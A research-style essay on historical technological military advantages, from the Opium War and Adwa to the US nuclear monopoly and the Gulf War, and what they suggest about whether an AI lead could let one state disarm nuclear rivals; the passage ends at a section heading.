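In 1839 a Chinese official, Lin Zexu, seized and destroyed the opium that British merchants were selling at Canton. Britain responded with a war that lasted until 1842, eventually sending about 19,000 soldiers and sailors, many of them Indian. China's Qing dynasty had hundreds of thousands of soldiers, but they were spread along a long coast and had to march overland while the British moved by sea.

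The most famous British ship was the *Nemesis*, an iron steamer that needed less than two metres of water. Koxinga's light boats had been able to escape Dutch warships in the shallows, but Chinese junks could not escape the *Nemesis* there. In January 1841 she helped destroy a squadron of junks near Canton. About 280 Chinese died in that day's fighting, while the British had 38 wounded and none killed.

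In the summer of 1842, steamers helped bring the fleet up the Yangtze to Zhenjiang, where the river crosses the Grand Canal, which carried much of Beijing's grain. The British took the city, and the Qing government made peace in August. Fewer than a hundred British and Indian troops had died in combat, though disease killed many more. Estimates of the Chinese killed and wounded range from about 7,000 to 20,000.

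Most of the British warships still relied on sails, and their heavy guns could probably have beaten the coastal forts without steamers. Steam made the biggest difference on the rivers, where it let the British threaten the capital's food supply without reaching the city itself.

Britain gained Hong Kong, access to five ports and 21 million silver dollars. These were large concessions from an empire whose armies had matched European ones well into the eighteenth century. But Britain did not try to govern China, and the Qing stayed in power until 1912.

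### Omdurman and Adwa

Two battles in north-east Africa, less than three years apart, had opposite results.

| | Adwa, March 1896 | Omdurman, September 1898 |
|---|---|---|
| European-led army | 14,500–17,800 | 25,800, about two-thirds Egyptian and Sudanese |
| African opponents | 73,000–100,000 or more | 35,000–50,000 |
| Dead on the European-led side | About 6,000 | 48 |
| Dead on the other side | 3,900–7,000 | About 12,000 |

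The battle of Omdurman was part of a British campaign to recover Sudan. A religious leader known as the Mahdi had driven out the Egyptians, whose country Britain controlled. His followers destroyed an Egyptian army in 1883 and captured Khartoum in 1885, although both forces they defeated had modern rifles.

Herbert Kitchener, who led the reconquest, took more than two years to reach Khartoum. His men built a railway across the desert to bypass a great bend in the Nile and brought up gunboats in pieces. When the Mahdists charged across an open plain at Omdurman, his artillery opened fire from 2,750 metres. They lost about 4,000 men in the first attack, and none got within 50 metres of the British line. Later that day, Kitchener's troops killed some of the wounded. Winston Churchill, who was there, privately thought Kitchener had been too brutal.

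Parts of the battle were closer than the casualties suggest. The Mahdists nearly caught the slow camel troops in the open before two gunboats drove the pursuers off. A brigade of about 3,000 men then had to hold off some 15,000 attackers until help came. If the Mahdists had timed their attacks better, they might have destroyed one of these units, though probably not the whole army.

A few days later, Kitchener went further up the Nile to Fashoda, where a small French expedition had raised its flag. This time he negotiated. The French had comparable weapons at home, and a clash could have started a war between the two countries. France eventually withdrew, partly because Britain had a stronger navy.

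Ethiopia had already shown at Adwa that an African state could get the new weapons too. Italy claimed that an 1889 treaty had made Ethiopia its protectorate. The Ethiopian version only gave Emperor Menelik II the option of using Italian diplomats, and he rejected Italy's claim.

Caulk (1972) writes in *Firearms and Princely Power in Ethiopia in the Nineteenth Century* that cavalry dominated Ethiopian warfare until the second half of the century. By the century's last quarter, nobody could seriously compete for national leadership without breech-loaders. Italy had supplied many of them. According to incomplete Italian records, it had helped Menelik acquire more than 14,000 muzzle-loaders, about as many Remington rifles, and 5,800 other rifles and carbines. According to Forgotten Weapons' *The Gras in Ethiopia*, Russia armed Ethiopia because it was a fellow Orthodox Christian country, and France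 did so to hinder Italian expansion. Weapons and Warfare estimates that Menelik's army may have had as many as 100,000 breech-loaders by 1896.

Menelik also needed money and political support. *The Battle of Adwa* (Milkias and Metaferia, 2005) describes how he raised foreign loans, expanded trade and won over rival nobles whom the Italians had tried to turn against him. He could then call up soldiers from across the country.

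The Italian commander, Oreste Baratieri, had less than five days' food left and was under pressure from Rome to act. He advanced at night with poor maps, and his columns lost touch with one another. Many of his men carried older rifles because he wanted to use up the old cartridges. The Ethiopians overwhelmed the columns separately, and Italy had to recognise Ethiopia's independence.

Ethiopia's rifles were one of several reasons for the different results. Menelik also outnumbered the Italians by about five to one, while the Mahdists outnumbered their opponents by two to one at most, and Italian mistakes helped him. But without modern rifles, his army could have been defeated despite its size, as the Mahdists were at Omdurman.

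Ethiopia had closed the gap in rifles but not in industry. Its efforts to make its own arms produced little more than a cartridge factory and a powder mill. Caulk finds that the imported guns also helped to keep power fragmented, because provincial lords got rifles and even machine guns.

Italy invaded Ethiopia again in 1935. At Amba Aradam in February 1936, the Italians had 5,000 machine guns and 170 aircraft, while the Ethiopians had 400 machine guns. The Italians suffered about 800 casualties and the Ethiopians about 18,000. Menelik's weapons purchases had kept Ethiopia independent for forty years, but European factories kept producing new weapons during that time.

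Modern guns did not always help the people who bought them. According to a review in Connections of Headrick's book, Native American and Zulu warriors fought effectively with bows and thrusting spears. Many warriors preferred guns because they could use them without getting close to the enemy, even when guns made them less effective.

### How Japan caught up

Japan had fallen behind during its long peace under the Tokugawa. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with an American squadron that included steam warships, and demanded that Japan open its ports. Fifteen years later, rebels overthrew the Tokugawa in the name of the young emperor Meiji.

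The Meiji government did much more than buy weapons. In the early 1870s it abolished the lords' domains, introduced conscription and created a national land tax. It also hired foreign officers and engineers and built schools, railways and arsenals.

In 1905, the Japanese fleet destroyed a Russian fleet at Tsushima, killing about 5,000 men and losing 117. British shipyards had built all four Japanese battleships there, so Japan had still not caught up in every industry. But it had the revenue to buy them and crews trained to use them. Hoffman names Japan as the only non-European power, apart from the United States, that would have dared to stand up to European forces in 1914.

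Headrick contrasts Japan with early nineteenth-century Egypt, whose attempt to copy Western technology failed. Egypt's ruler, Muhammad Ali, had also built arms factories and a conscript army. But in 1840–41 Britain and other European powers forced him to give up most of his conquests and limit his army to 18,000 men. Weak institutions may have held Egypt back, but stronger countries also intervened before it could catch up.

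### Why Britain did not rule the world

Britain industrialised first, but that was not enough for it to dominate the world. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that Britain's share of world output rose from about 5% in 1820 to 9% in 1870, then slipped to about 8% by 1913. Its lead in manufacturing was larger but did not last. Paul Bairoch, another economic historian, estimated that Britain made about 2% of the world's manufactured goods in 1750, 23% in 1880 and 14% in 1913. By then the United States made 32%, and Germany had also overtaken Britain.

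Britain built the largest empire in history, with about a quarter of the world's land, but other states held the rest of the 84%. Several of them had their own factories, railways and machine guns. They also armed one another's opponents, as France and Russia did in Ethiopia.

Britain had tried to keep its technology at home. In 1719 Parliament banned craftsmen from emigrating to France or other rival countries, mainly to keep iron founders and watchmakers, according to an extract from the publisher Grove Atlantic. Later laws banned the export of textile machinery, and by 1786 they also covered equipment for the metal, paper, glass, pottery and leather trades.

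Other countries worked hard to get around these laws. According to ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer*, France employed John Holker, an exile from near Manchester, to recruit English workers and obtain samples of tools and products. Jeremy (1977), in *Damming the Flood*, uses government records to show that the restrictions became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce. Emigrants lied under oath about their trades, and one cutler, Samuel Mearbeck, reached Boston with his tools.

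According to the blog post *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, smugglers loaded heavy machines at major ports and could buy insurance against being caught. British policy also failed to keep up as more of the important knowledge moved from craftsmen's heads into machines and blueprints.

The mathematician Charles Babbage, in *On the Exportation of Machinery*, complained that Britain's export ban sacrificed the interests of machine makers to those of other manufacturers. Parliament let skilled workers leave in 1824 but did not lift the ban on machinery until 1843, so for nineteen years an engineer could legally go abroad and build a machine that his old employer was not allowed to export.

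The laws may still have slowed the transfer. *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* finds that efforts to block it, along with markets and technical problems, affected when and how new machines reached the Philadelphia area. The blog post also warns against assuming that modern controls will fail the same way. A spinning jenny was simple to copy, while chipmaking equipment has thousands of parts from many countries, and today's governments are much better at enforcement.

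### Electricity and military power

Unlike the machine gun, which has essentially one use, some inventions change almost every part of an economy. Ding and Dafoe (2021) study electricity in *Engines of Power* because people often compare it with AI. They call it a general-purpose technology, meaning one that keeps improving, has varied uses across many industries, and depends on changes in other technologies for much of its value. For example, replacing a factory's steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The big gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor and reorganised the work.

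Electricity changed war in many small ways. Searchlights protected forts at night, telephones and telegraphs helped coordinate large armies, and electrical instruments let one officer aim and fire all of a ship's heavy guns together. Very few people foresaw which uses would matter, and many expected electric death rays. Bradley Fiske, a US naval officer and one of the most perceptive writers on the subject, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". By the First World War, warships had difficulty operating without it.

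Electricity also helped countries produce more weapons of every kind. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power in American factories in 1899 and 55% in 1919. Britain had 154 military aircraft in 1914, when the war began, and was building 30,000 a year by the end of the war. Ding and Dafoe attribute surges like this to cheap electricity, though governments were also spending far more on weapons.

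These changes took decades. The first practical dynamos date from the 1870s, but they did not have their full effect on American manufacturing until the 1920s. The US Navy could have used radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully, partly because captains feared losing their independence at sea. Radar, one of the most important military uses of electricity, did not matter until the Second World War.

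Ding and Dafoe argue that general-purpose technologies make it harder for weaker countries to catch up, because a military needs engineers, suppliers and repair workers for hundreds of different uses and can find enough of them only in a country with a strong civilian industry. Some other scholars think these technologies help weaker countries catch up, because private companies develop them and they spread easily.

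Their main evidence is a comparison of Britain and Russia. The Russian armed forces trained scientists, sponsored research and tried to create a domestic electrical industry. Russia did well in a few areas. Its electric mines were so good that Japan sent a delegation in 1877 to learn about them, and in 1904 Russia was the first country to jam enemy radio in battle. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and relied on foreign parts, which stopped arriving when the First World War began. At Tannenberg in 1914, where Germany captured about 100,000 men, German commanders could follow Russian plans because the Russians lacked the equipment and training to encrypt their messages.

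Britain was also much richer than Russia. Ding and Dafoe therefore looked at submarines, which had few civilian uses, to separate the effect of electrical industry from that of general wealth and military competence. Russia was much closer to Britain in submarines, with 18 diesel-electric boats before the war, some of them as good as any abroad. This supports their argument, but not conclusively, because submarines themselves depended on electric motors and batteries, and Russia's submarine programme suffered when it lost access to German engines.

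Germany is harder to fit into the theory. It had a stronger electrical industry than Britain, yet Britain was better at intercepting and reading enemy radio messages. Luck helped Britain, because Russia recovered a German naval codebook from a wrecked cruiser in 1914 and gave it a copy. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that one historical case can support only limited generalisations.

From this case they draw several lessons about AI:

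- Its largest military effects will probably come from many improvements in logistics, intelligence, communications and manufacturing, not from a single weapon.
- These effects may take a long time. If AI follows the same timetable as electricity, counting from the breakthroughs of the early 2010s, they might not fully arrive until around the 2050s.
- Countries with many competent AI engineers will benefit more than those with a few star researchers.
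- Confident predictions about AI's final effect on war deserve a lot of scepticism.

The date is the weakest of these conclusions. Ding and Dafoe mention evidence that newer technologies raise productivity sooner than older ones did. People who expect an intelligence explosion think AI could squeeze decades of industrial change into a few years. If so, electricity would be a poor guide to the timing.

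The argument about industry depends less on the date. A country that copied a leading AI model would still need chips, power stations, engineers and factories to get the model's full military value. Poorer countries would therefore find it hard to catch up, much as Ethiopia could buy rifles but not an aircraft industry. These requirements would protect a leader much less from another large industrial power, which would already have most of what it needed.

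## The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–1949

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, dropped two on Japan the following month, and remained the only country with the bomb until the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. Steamships and machine guns had never been limited to one country in this way, since several had them in the nineteenth century. The United States also had by far the world's largest economy during its monopoly, so this was when a new weapon was most likely to let one state dominate all the others.

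### Few bombs and few bombers

The US Department of Energy (1993) counts only two bombs in the American stockpile in 1945 and thirteen in 1947. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher totals, but they too stay below forty until 1948. The bombs weighed about four tons each, and at first only specially modified B-29 bombers could carry them. Jacob Battle, writing for the US Military Academy at West Point, counts 22 of these aircraft in 1947.

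| Year | Bombs (official count) | Bombs (Gartner) | Aircraft able to carry them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 46 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 23 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 22 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | About 60 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | – |

As late as 1947, none of the bombs was assembled and ready, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The civilian Atomic Energy Commission kept the parts and would have had to put the bombs together before handing them over. Weapons and Warfare estimates that the bomber crews would have needed five or six days just to leave their base in New Mexico, collect the bombs and reach a forward base overseas.

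The rest of the American military was shrinking fast. The army fell from more than 8 million soldiers during the war to 990,000 by mid-1947, with a single division left in Europe. American planners thought the Soviet Union could mobilise 245 divisions and overrun most of Europe in 45 days.

Their war plans therefore gave up most of the continent at the start. Under Pincher, a plan from 1946, the Western armies would retreat to the Pyrenees while bombers attacked the Soviet Union from bases in places such as Britain. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans* adds that the planners knew too little about the Soviet Union to analyse targets in detail. Later plans relied more on atomic weapons and eventually called for up to 292 bombs, many more than the United States had in 1949.

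Military leaders also doubted that bombing would win the war. In May 1949 a committee of senior officers expected the planned air offensive to kill as many as 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40% (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*). They did not think it would force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe.

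### What the monopoly gained

The Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe while the United States had the only atomic bombs. The physicist Herbert York recalls in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that Czechoslovak communists seized power in 1948 in the shadow of the Soviet army. The same year, the Soviets blockaded the western sectors of Berlin. In early 1949 Chinese communists captured Beijing.

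President Harry Truman answered the Soviet blockade of Berlin with an airlift. He also sent B-29s to Britain, but not the kind that could carry atomic bombs, according to *Making the H-Bomb* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. Steven Rearden writes in the Pentagon's official history that the crisis nearly led to a military showdown. The Soviets lifted the blockade in May 1949.

It is hard to tell how much the bomb contributed to that outcome. The airlift had kept the city supplied through the winter, and that alone may explain why the Soviets gave up. But fear of a wider war may also have kept them from shooting at the transport planes. The bomb may also have deterred an invasion of Western Europe, though historians have found little sign that Stalin planned one. In 1946 he told a journalist that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves.

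According to CrimeReads, the American government had no official policy on what circumstances would justify an atomic attack, or on what targets. A September 1948 report to the National Security Council, quoted in a staff study in Foreign Relations of the United States (1952), advised against deciding this in advance. The threat Soviet leaders faced was therefore vague and backed by a small arsenal, and the United States could not use it to make them leave countries their army already occupied.

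### Why the United States did not attack

Some people wanted to use the monopoly before it ended. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the West to threaten war if the Soviet Union refused international control of atomic energy.

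The government never adopted these ideas. In April 1950 the policy paper NSC 68 rejected preventive war (an attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger). It argued that bombing alone would probably not make the Soviets surrender, that they could still conquer most of Europe and Asia, and that many Americans would find an unprovoked attack morally repugnant.

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who study AI and national security, discussed the decision in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Winter-Levy emphasised that American leaders did not think the public would tolerate a surprise nuclear attack, and that they did not want to start another war or look like the aggressor.

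Restraint was only part of the reason, since the United States could not have conquered the Soviet Union in 1947 with thirteen unassembled bombs. By 1949 it could have done terrible damage, but its officers did not expect this to win the war. The case is therefore weaker evidence than people sometimes assume of how a leader would behave if it could disarm its rivals with little harm to itself.

### How the monopoly ended

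Soviet spies had followed the American project closely. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. The historian David Holloway estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years.

The Soviet Union had excellent physicists and would probably have built a bomb by the early 1950s even without stolen designs. The designs did not supply uranium, which was scarce at first, and the Soviets still had to build mines, reactors and a plutonium plant, which they did using a huge amount of prison labour. A poorer or less organised state with the same documents would have taken much longer.

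The Soviets built an atomic bomb sooner than the Americans expected. Groves had predicted that they might need up to twenty years, and in July 1949 the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date. A leading state that relied on these estimates would have overestimated how long it had to use its advantage before a rival caught up.

The United States kept a large numerical lead for years afterwards. In the late 1950s, many Americans feared a "missile gap" in the Soviets' favour, but a 1961 intelligence estimate found only four Soviet intercontinental missiles, compared with about forty American ones. Soviet bombers and shorter-range missiles could still have caused enormous damage, especially in Europe. The American stockpile kept growing until 1967, when it reached 31,255 warheads, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*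 (2013).

### Secure second strike

A country has a secure second strike if enough of its weapons would survive any attack to devastate the attacker. The United States achieves this by spreading its weapons among underground silos, submarines and bombers. Russia and China do the same and also drive missiles around on large trucks, while Britain relies on submarines alone.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the effect as a formula. Suppose an attack has a probability π of destroying all the victim's weapons. It costs I to carry out, and it brings retaliation worth D in damage if it fails. The attack is worthwhile only if the value of winning is more than

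(I + (1 − π)D) / π

If I is 1 and D is 100, an attacker with a 50% chance of success needs a prize worth more than 102. At 90% the figure falls to about 12, and at 99% to about 2. Deterrence can therefore be strong even if retaliation is fairly unlikely, provided the retaliation would be terrible enough. But deterrence weakens quickly as the attacker's chance of success approaches 100%.

The political scientist James Fearon compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction (*One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, 2025). Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of disaster, so a weaker state can prevail if it cares more about the outcome. Before nuclear weapons, war was more like a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won.

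North Korea is his main example. Its population is 7% of America's and its economy is tiny. The United States has thousands more warheads but has not been able to make North Korea give up its nuclear programme.

The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann tested this more broadly by examining more than 200 threats between 1918 and 2001 in which a state demanded that another change its behaviour or face force. States with nuclear weapons got their way about a fifth of the time, and states without them about a third. After allowing for other differences, Sechser and Fuhrmann found no sign that nuclear weapons made threats more effective, though they do not conclude that the weapons made them less so. They argue that nuclear weapons are poor tools for seizing disputed land, and that using one over anything short of survival would harm the attacker too much for the threat to be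 believable.

Matthew Kroenig, another political scientist, disagrees. He studied 20 crises between nuclear-armed states and found that the side with more warheads achieved its aims about half the time, while the side with fewer did so about one time in seven. He thinks a state that expects to suffer less in a nuclear war can accept more risk.

The two findings are partly compatible, because Kroenig counts successful defence as well as successful demands. His sample is small, and the same few countries, above all the United States, appear in it repeatedly. Sechser and Fuhrmann's sample is larger but may leave out powerful states' easiest successes, because such states may get what they want without making an explicit threat. They tried to correct for this, but no statistical method can fully account for threats that nobody needed to make. At most, a numerical lead seems to have improved a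 state's bargaining position, but it never gave the state control over a nuclear-armed rival.

### The AI wonder weapon

Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, warns that AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon" that gives its first owner a large advantage. He developed the idea with his RAND colleague Joel Predd. Mitre asked US senators to imagine an AI model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of people. Such a model might find so many flaws in an enemy's computer systems that a single cyberattack could prevent the enemy from retaliating with one of its own.

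That would be a serious advantage, but it would not by itself stop a nuclear missile. Mitre also thinks the history of military innovation shows that adopting a technology well matters more than getting it first. Erin Dumbacher, a nuclear security expert, is more sceptical, arguing in *The Path of Most Resistance* (2025) that AGI would be an information technology like the internet, and would have military effects only after someone built it into weapons or infrastructure.

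Leopold Aschenbrenner goes much further in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects billions of automated scientists to make a century of military progress in less than a decade, and he compares a lead of one to three years to America's advantage over Iraq in 1991. He thinks such a lead would be enough to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could launch. Better sensors would locate submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of mouse-sized drones would sabotage the weapons, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

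Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, identify two conditions for superintelligence to give its first developer a decisive military advantage. It must increase military power so quickly that rivals cannot keep up by developing their own systems, and it must be able to defeat nuclear deterrents. The American monopoly of the 1940s met neither condition well. The stockpile took years to grow, and the Soviet army could threaten Western Europe even without atomic bombs.

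An AI lead could grow faster than the early nuclear stockpile did, since a developer can copy a trained model in minutes if it has the hardware to run it. But most of Aschenbrenner's examples also require sensors, drones or interceptors, which someone would have to manufacture.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

A missile submarine can stay underwater for months and may carry as many as 200 warheads. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly have to listen for submarines. Modern ones are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with one another.

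AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites to find submarines. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) proposes a large network of radar satellites to look for the wakes that submarines leave on the surface. Laser satellites could detect submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Neither method can follow a submarine continuously, so underwater drones would have to trail it.

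Winter-Levy replies that covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of drones, and most of today's drones cannot stay out for long. Defenders could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Russia and China can also keep their submarines close to home, where they are easier to protect. Fearon mentions a suggestion that countries could put submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Baikal or Lake Superior.

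The Cold War offers some support for both sides. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy became quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea to reach the Atlantic. But it could never be sure of destroying them all.

Mobile launchers are probably easier to find. Intelligence agencies already have more satellite images than their analysts can study, and AI is very good at recognising patterns in large collections of images. An attacker that could narrow down each launcher's position would need far fewer warheads to destroy it. But defenders have cheap responses, including decoy trucks, nets over roads and faster driving. In a crisis they could also attack the satellites.

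An attacker must succeed against every target at almost the same time. If it had an independent 95% chance of destroying each of twelve submarines, it would have only a 54% chance of destroying all twelve. At 99% each, the chance would rise to 89%, and the attacker would still have to deal with silos, launchers and bombers. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, argues that combining all the necessary sensor data may be impossible for any computer, which is a stronger claim than Winter-Levy is willing to make.

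### Missile defence

If a first strike had already destroyed most of an arsenal, a missile defence system would have to stop only the missiles that survived. That would still be very hard. Missiles fired between the United States and Russia or China travel at about twenty times the speed of sound and arrive in about half an hour. They can carry decoys that cost much less than the interceptors used against them. Winter-Levy cites a possible cost of $3.5 trillion over twenty years for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

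Pimpale thinks AI could change these economics. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so the defender is bound to lose a spending race. If automation cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the defender would win. It could then put tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, an idea the United States abandoned because of the cost.

By his illustrative numbers, cost would have to fall a hundredfold. He forecasts a fall of about tenfold by the mid-2030s, which would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile.

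Pimpale's data on two rocket companies also suggest that large savings would be difficult. Research and administration account for roughly half to two-thirds of their spending, so eliminating both would make rockets two or three times cheaper. To make them ten times cheaper, AI would also have to greatly reduce the cost of parts and manufacturing. Pimpale thinks it could, because many expensive components are made of cheap materials but require a lot of engineering work. Military products may offer larger savings, since security clearances and paperwork make them especially expensive.

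A perfect missile defence would still leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could cross an ocean underwater, partly because it worries about American missile defences. Fearon suggests that a threatened state could also smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory, as traffickers smuggle drugs. AI might help the rival find these devices, but the rival would have to be confident that it had found them all.

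### Disabling command networks

An attacker could also try to block the order to retaliate. America's nuclear command system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers. Winter-Levy finds this area the hardest to assess, because AI is already good at finding flaws in software and nobody outside the government knows how many flaws these systems have. Pimpale doubts that an attacker could hack a rival's launch-on-warning system outright. But he thinks the demonstrated ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to find flaws could help an attacker confuse or delay such a system, or make leaders trust it less.

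Fearon recommends isolating nuclear systems more thoroughly from outside networks. For radio messages, he suggests combining encryption with paper tables of random codes that only the sender and receiver have. Mathematical skill would not help an attacker guess a truly random code used only once.

Some bunkers are 700 metres underground, and a cyberattack would not necessarily stop retaliation that needed no new order. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may tell them what to do if a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to launch a retaliatory strike if its leaders were dead. According to an article in Lawfare, nuclear weapons and missiles can also work with 1950s technology, which gives hackers less to attack.

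The attacker also could not test its plan. Trying out malicious software on the real network could look like the start of a war, and a simulation would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a very secret system.

### How much time would the defender have?

Winter-Levy thinks that if AI improves faster than threatened states can adapt, there could be dangerous periods in which a first strike looks possible. Rivals would notice a huge new satellite network and have time to respond, but they might never notice that an AI system had become much better at analysing existing intelligence.

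Adaptation could be slow. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that modifying strategic defence systems generally takes a very long time. One essay in RAND's *Research and Commentary* argues that nuclear strategists had time to adapt but that strategists facing AGI will not. But a government can put up nets and build decoys much faster than it can design a new submarine.

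A leader might also be satisfied with less than perfect success. American policy has long been based on damage limitation, the idea that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Many academics think instead that destroying 90% of Russia's arsenal would be pointless, because the remaining weapons could still devastate the United States. On the damage-limitation view, AI could strengthen a leader's threats even if it could not make an attack safe.

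Pimpale adds that more accurate weapons could be much less powerful, and estimates that a future first strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. That would weaken one of the moral objections that applied in the 1940s, but the leading country would still have to risk its own cities on an untested plan. Overall, the replies suggest that a complete disarming strike is unlikely against a large, well-prepared nuclear power unless AI progress is extremely fast. They apply less to countries with small arsenals, and not at all to countries without nuclear weapons or an ally that has them.

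Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that even a mistaken belief that a rival can find every submarine could undermine deterrence. A frightened government might put its forces on higher alert or let junior officers launch weapons, either of which would make accidental war more likely.

### Sabotaging the leader

A state that expects its rival to gain a monopoly might attack before that happens. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that this threat could keep the peace, an arrangement they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). States would be deterred from seeking AI dominance alone because they expected rivals to sabotage the project, first through spying and covert interference, then through cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres.

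Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) resembles the preventive war that the United States rejected in the 1940s, except that the attacker would be the state that is behind in AI. It also requires good intelligence about a rival's progress, and the Americans misjudged by years when the Soviet Union would have the bomb.

Writing for RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) examined the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. A later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, summarises the objections: neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, there is no obvious point at which an attack would be justified, and a state that reached superintelligence quickly enough could prevent the attack.

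These objections are strongest against a plan to stop AI development completely. Limited sabotage seems much more feasible and might give a lagging state some time, but that state would still be behind, and the victim could hide its work or retaliate.

Katzke and Futerman think the risk of such attacks is a good reason not to race. They accept the racers' assumption that superintelligence would be decisive, but argue that this would make racing self-defeating. A rival that believed it was about to lose its nuclear deterrent might risk a limited war to prevent this. The speed that made the technology decisive would also make it harder to control, and a government that did keep control might gain too much power over its own citizens.

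Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the race as a game in which a lone racer scores 4 and two powers that both hold back score 3 each. If the danger of war and loss of control reduces the lone racer's score to 2.5, each power does better to hold back as long as it trusts the other to do the same. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma and recommend an agreement with inspections.

They expect that inspectors could distinguish a superintelligence project from ordinary commercial AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, are much less optimistic about monitoring AI. They argue that its military and civilian uses are so closely connected that inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets. Outsiders may be able to see a very large computing project without being able to tell what it is for.

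### Surviving a rival's lead

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) suggest that the United States should prepare to survive whatever happens in the AI race, without depending on winning it or slowing anyone down. They want to make the American AI industry more resilient, so that attacking it would achieve less, and to develop counters to an enemy's new AI-enabled weapons.

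During the Cold War, a country whose missiles could "ride out" a surprise attack did not have to launch them at the first warning, and its rival had less reason to attack. Similarly, a government that expected to survive a period of being behind in AI would have less reason to start a war over it.

One weakness in the comparison is that Cold War planners knew what a nuclear explosion would do to a silo, while nobody knows what weapons a superintelligence might invent. Still, many of the useful measures, such as isolated networks, backup communications and better-hidden launchers, protect a second strike anyway.

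Confidence in surviving could also affect how leaders behave in a crisis. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) ran exercises in which participants advised the US government after a sudden AI breakthrough. Those who believed that AGI would give a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures.

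## Precision weapons and drones, from the Gulf War to the 2026 war with Iran

The atomic bomb was of little use in smaller wars, so American planners also looked for an advantage in conventional weapons. From the 1970s, advances in computers and satellites gave the United States a long lead in guided bombs, satellite navigation and stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect on radar.

The first big test came after Iraq occupied Kuwait in 1990. The United States and 38 other countries began bombing Iraqi forces on 17 January 1991 (Jamieson, *The Victor*, 2015). After less than six weeks of air attacks, they needed only four days of ground fighting to drive the Iraqis out.

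Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, puts the coalition's losses in the 1991 Gulf War at 240 dead out of 795,000 troops, or fewer than one in 3,000. Israel's loss rate in the Six-Day War of 1967, a famously one-sided victory, was more than ten times as high. Many of America's best analysts had forecast the Gulf War casualties beforehand. The closest published forecast was three times too high, and most were more than ten times too high.

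Many officers and scholars concluded that they had seen a "revolution in military affairs". The idea came from Soviet theorists of the 1980s, who feared that American sensors and guided weapons would cancel out the Soviet army's larger numbers in Europe. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes such a revolution as a new combination of operational innovation and organisational change, often driven by technology, that makes earlier ways of fighting obsolete. The historians' term "military revolution" is broader because it also covers changes in states. After 1991, many people took "revolution in military affairs" to mean that precise strikes and better information would decide future wars.

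In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner also models a short lead in superintelligence on the Gulf War, which he uses to show what a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, yet it lost more than 3,000 tanks and the coalition lost 31. The coalition had better bombs, sensors, gunsights and aircraft, but no miraculous weapons.

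### Skill and Iraqi mistakes

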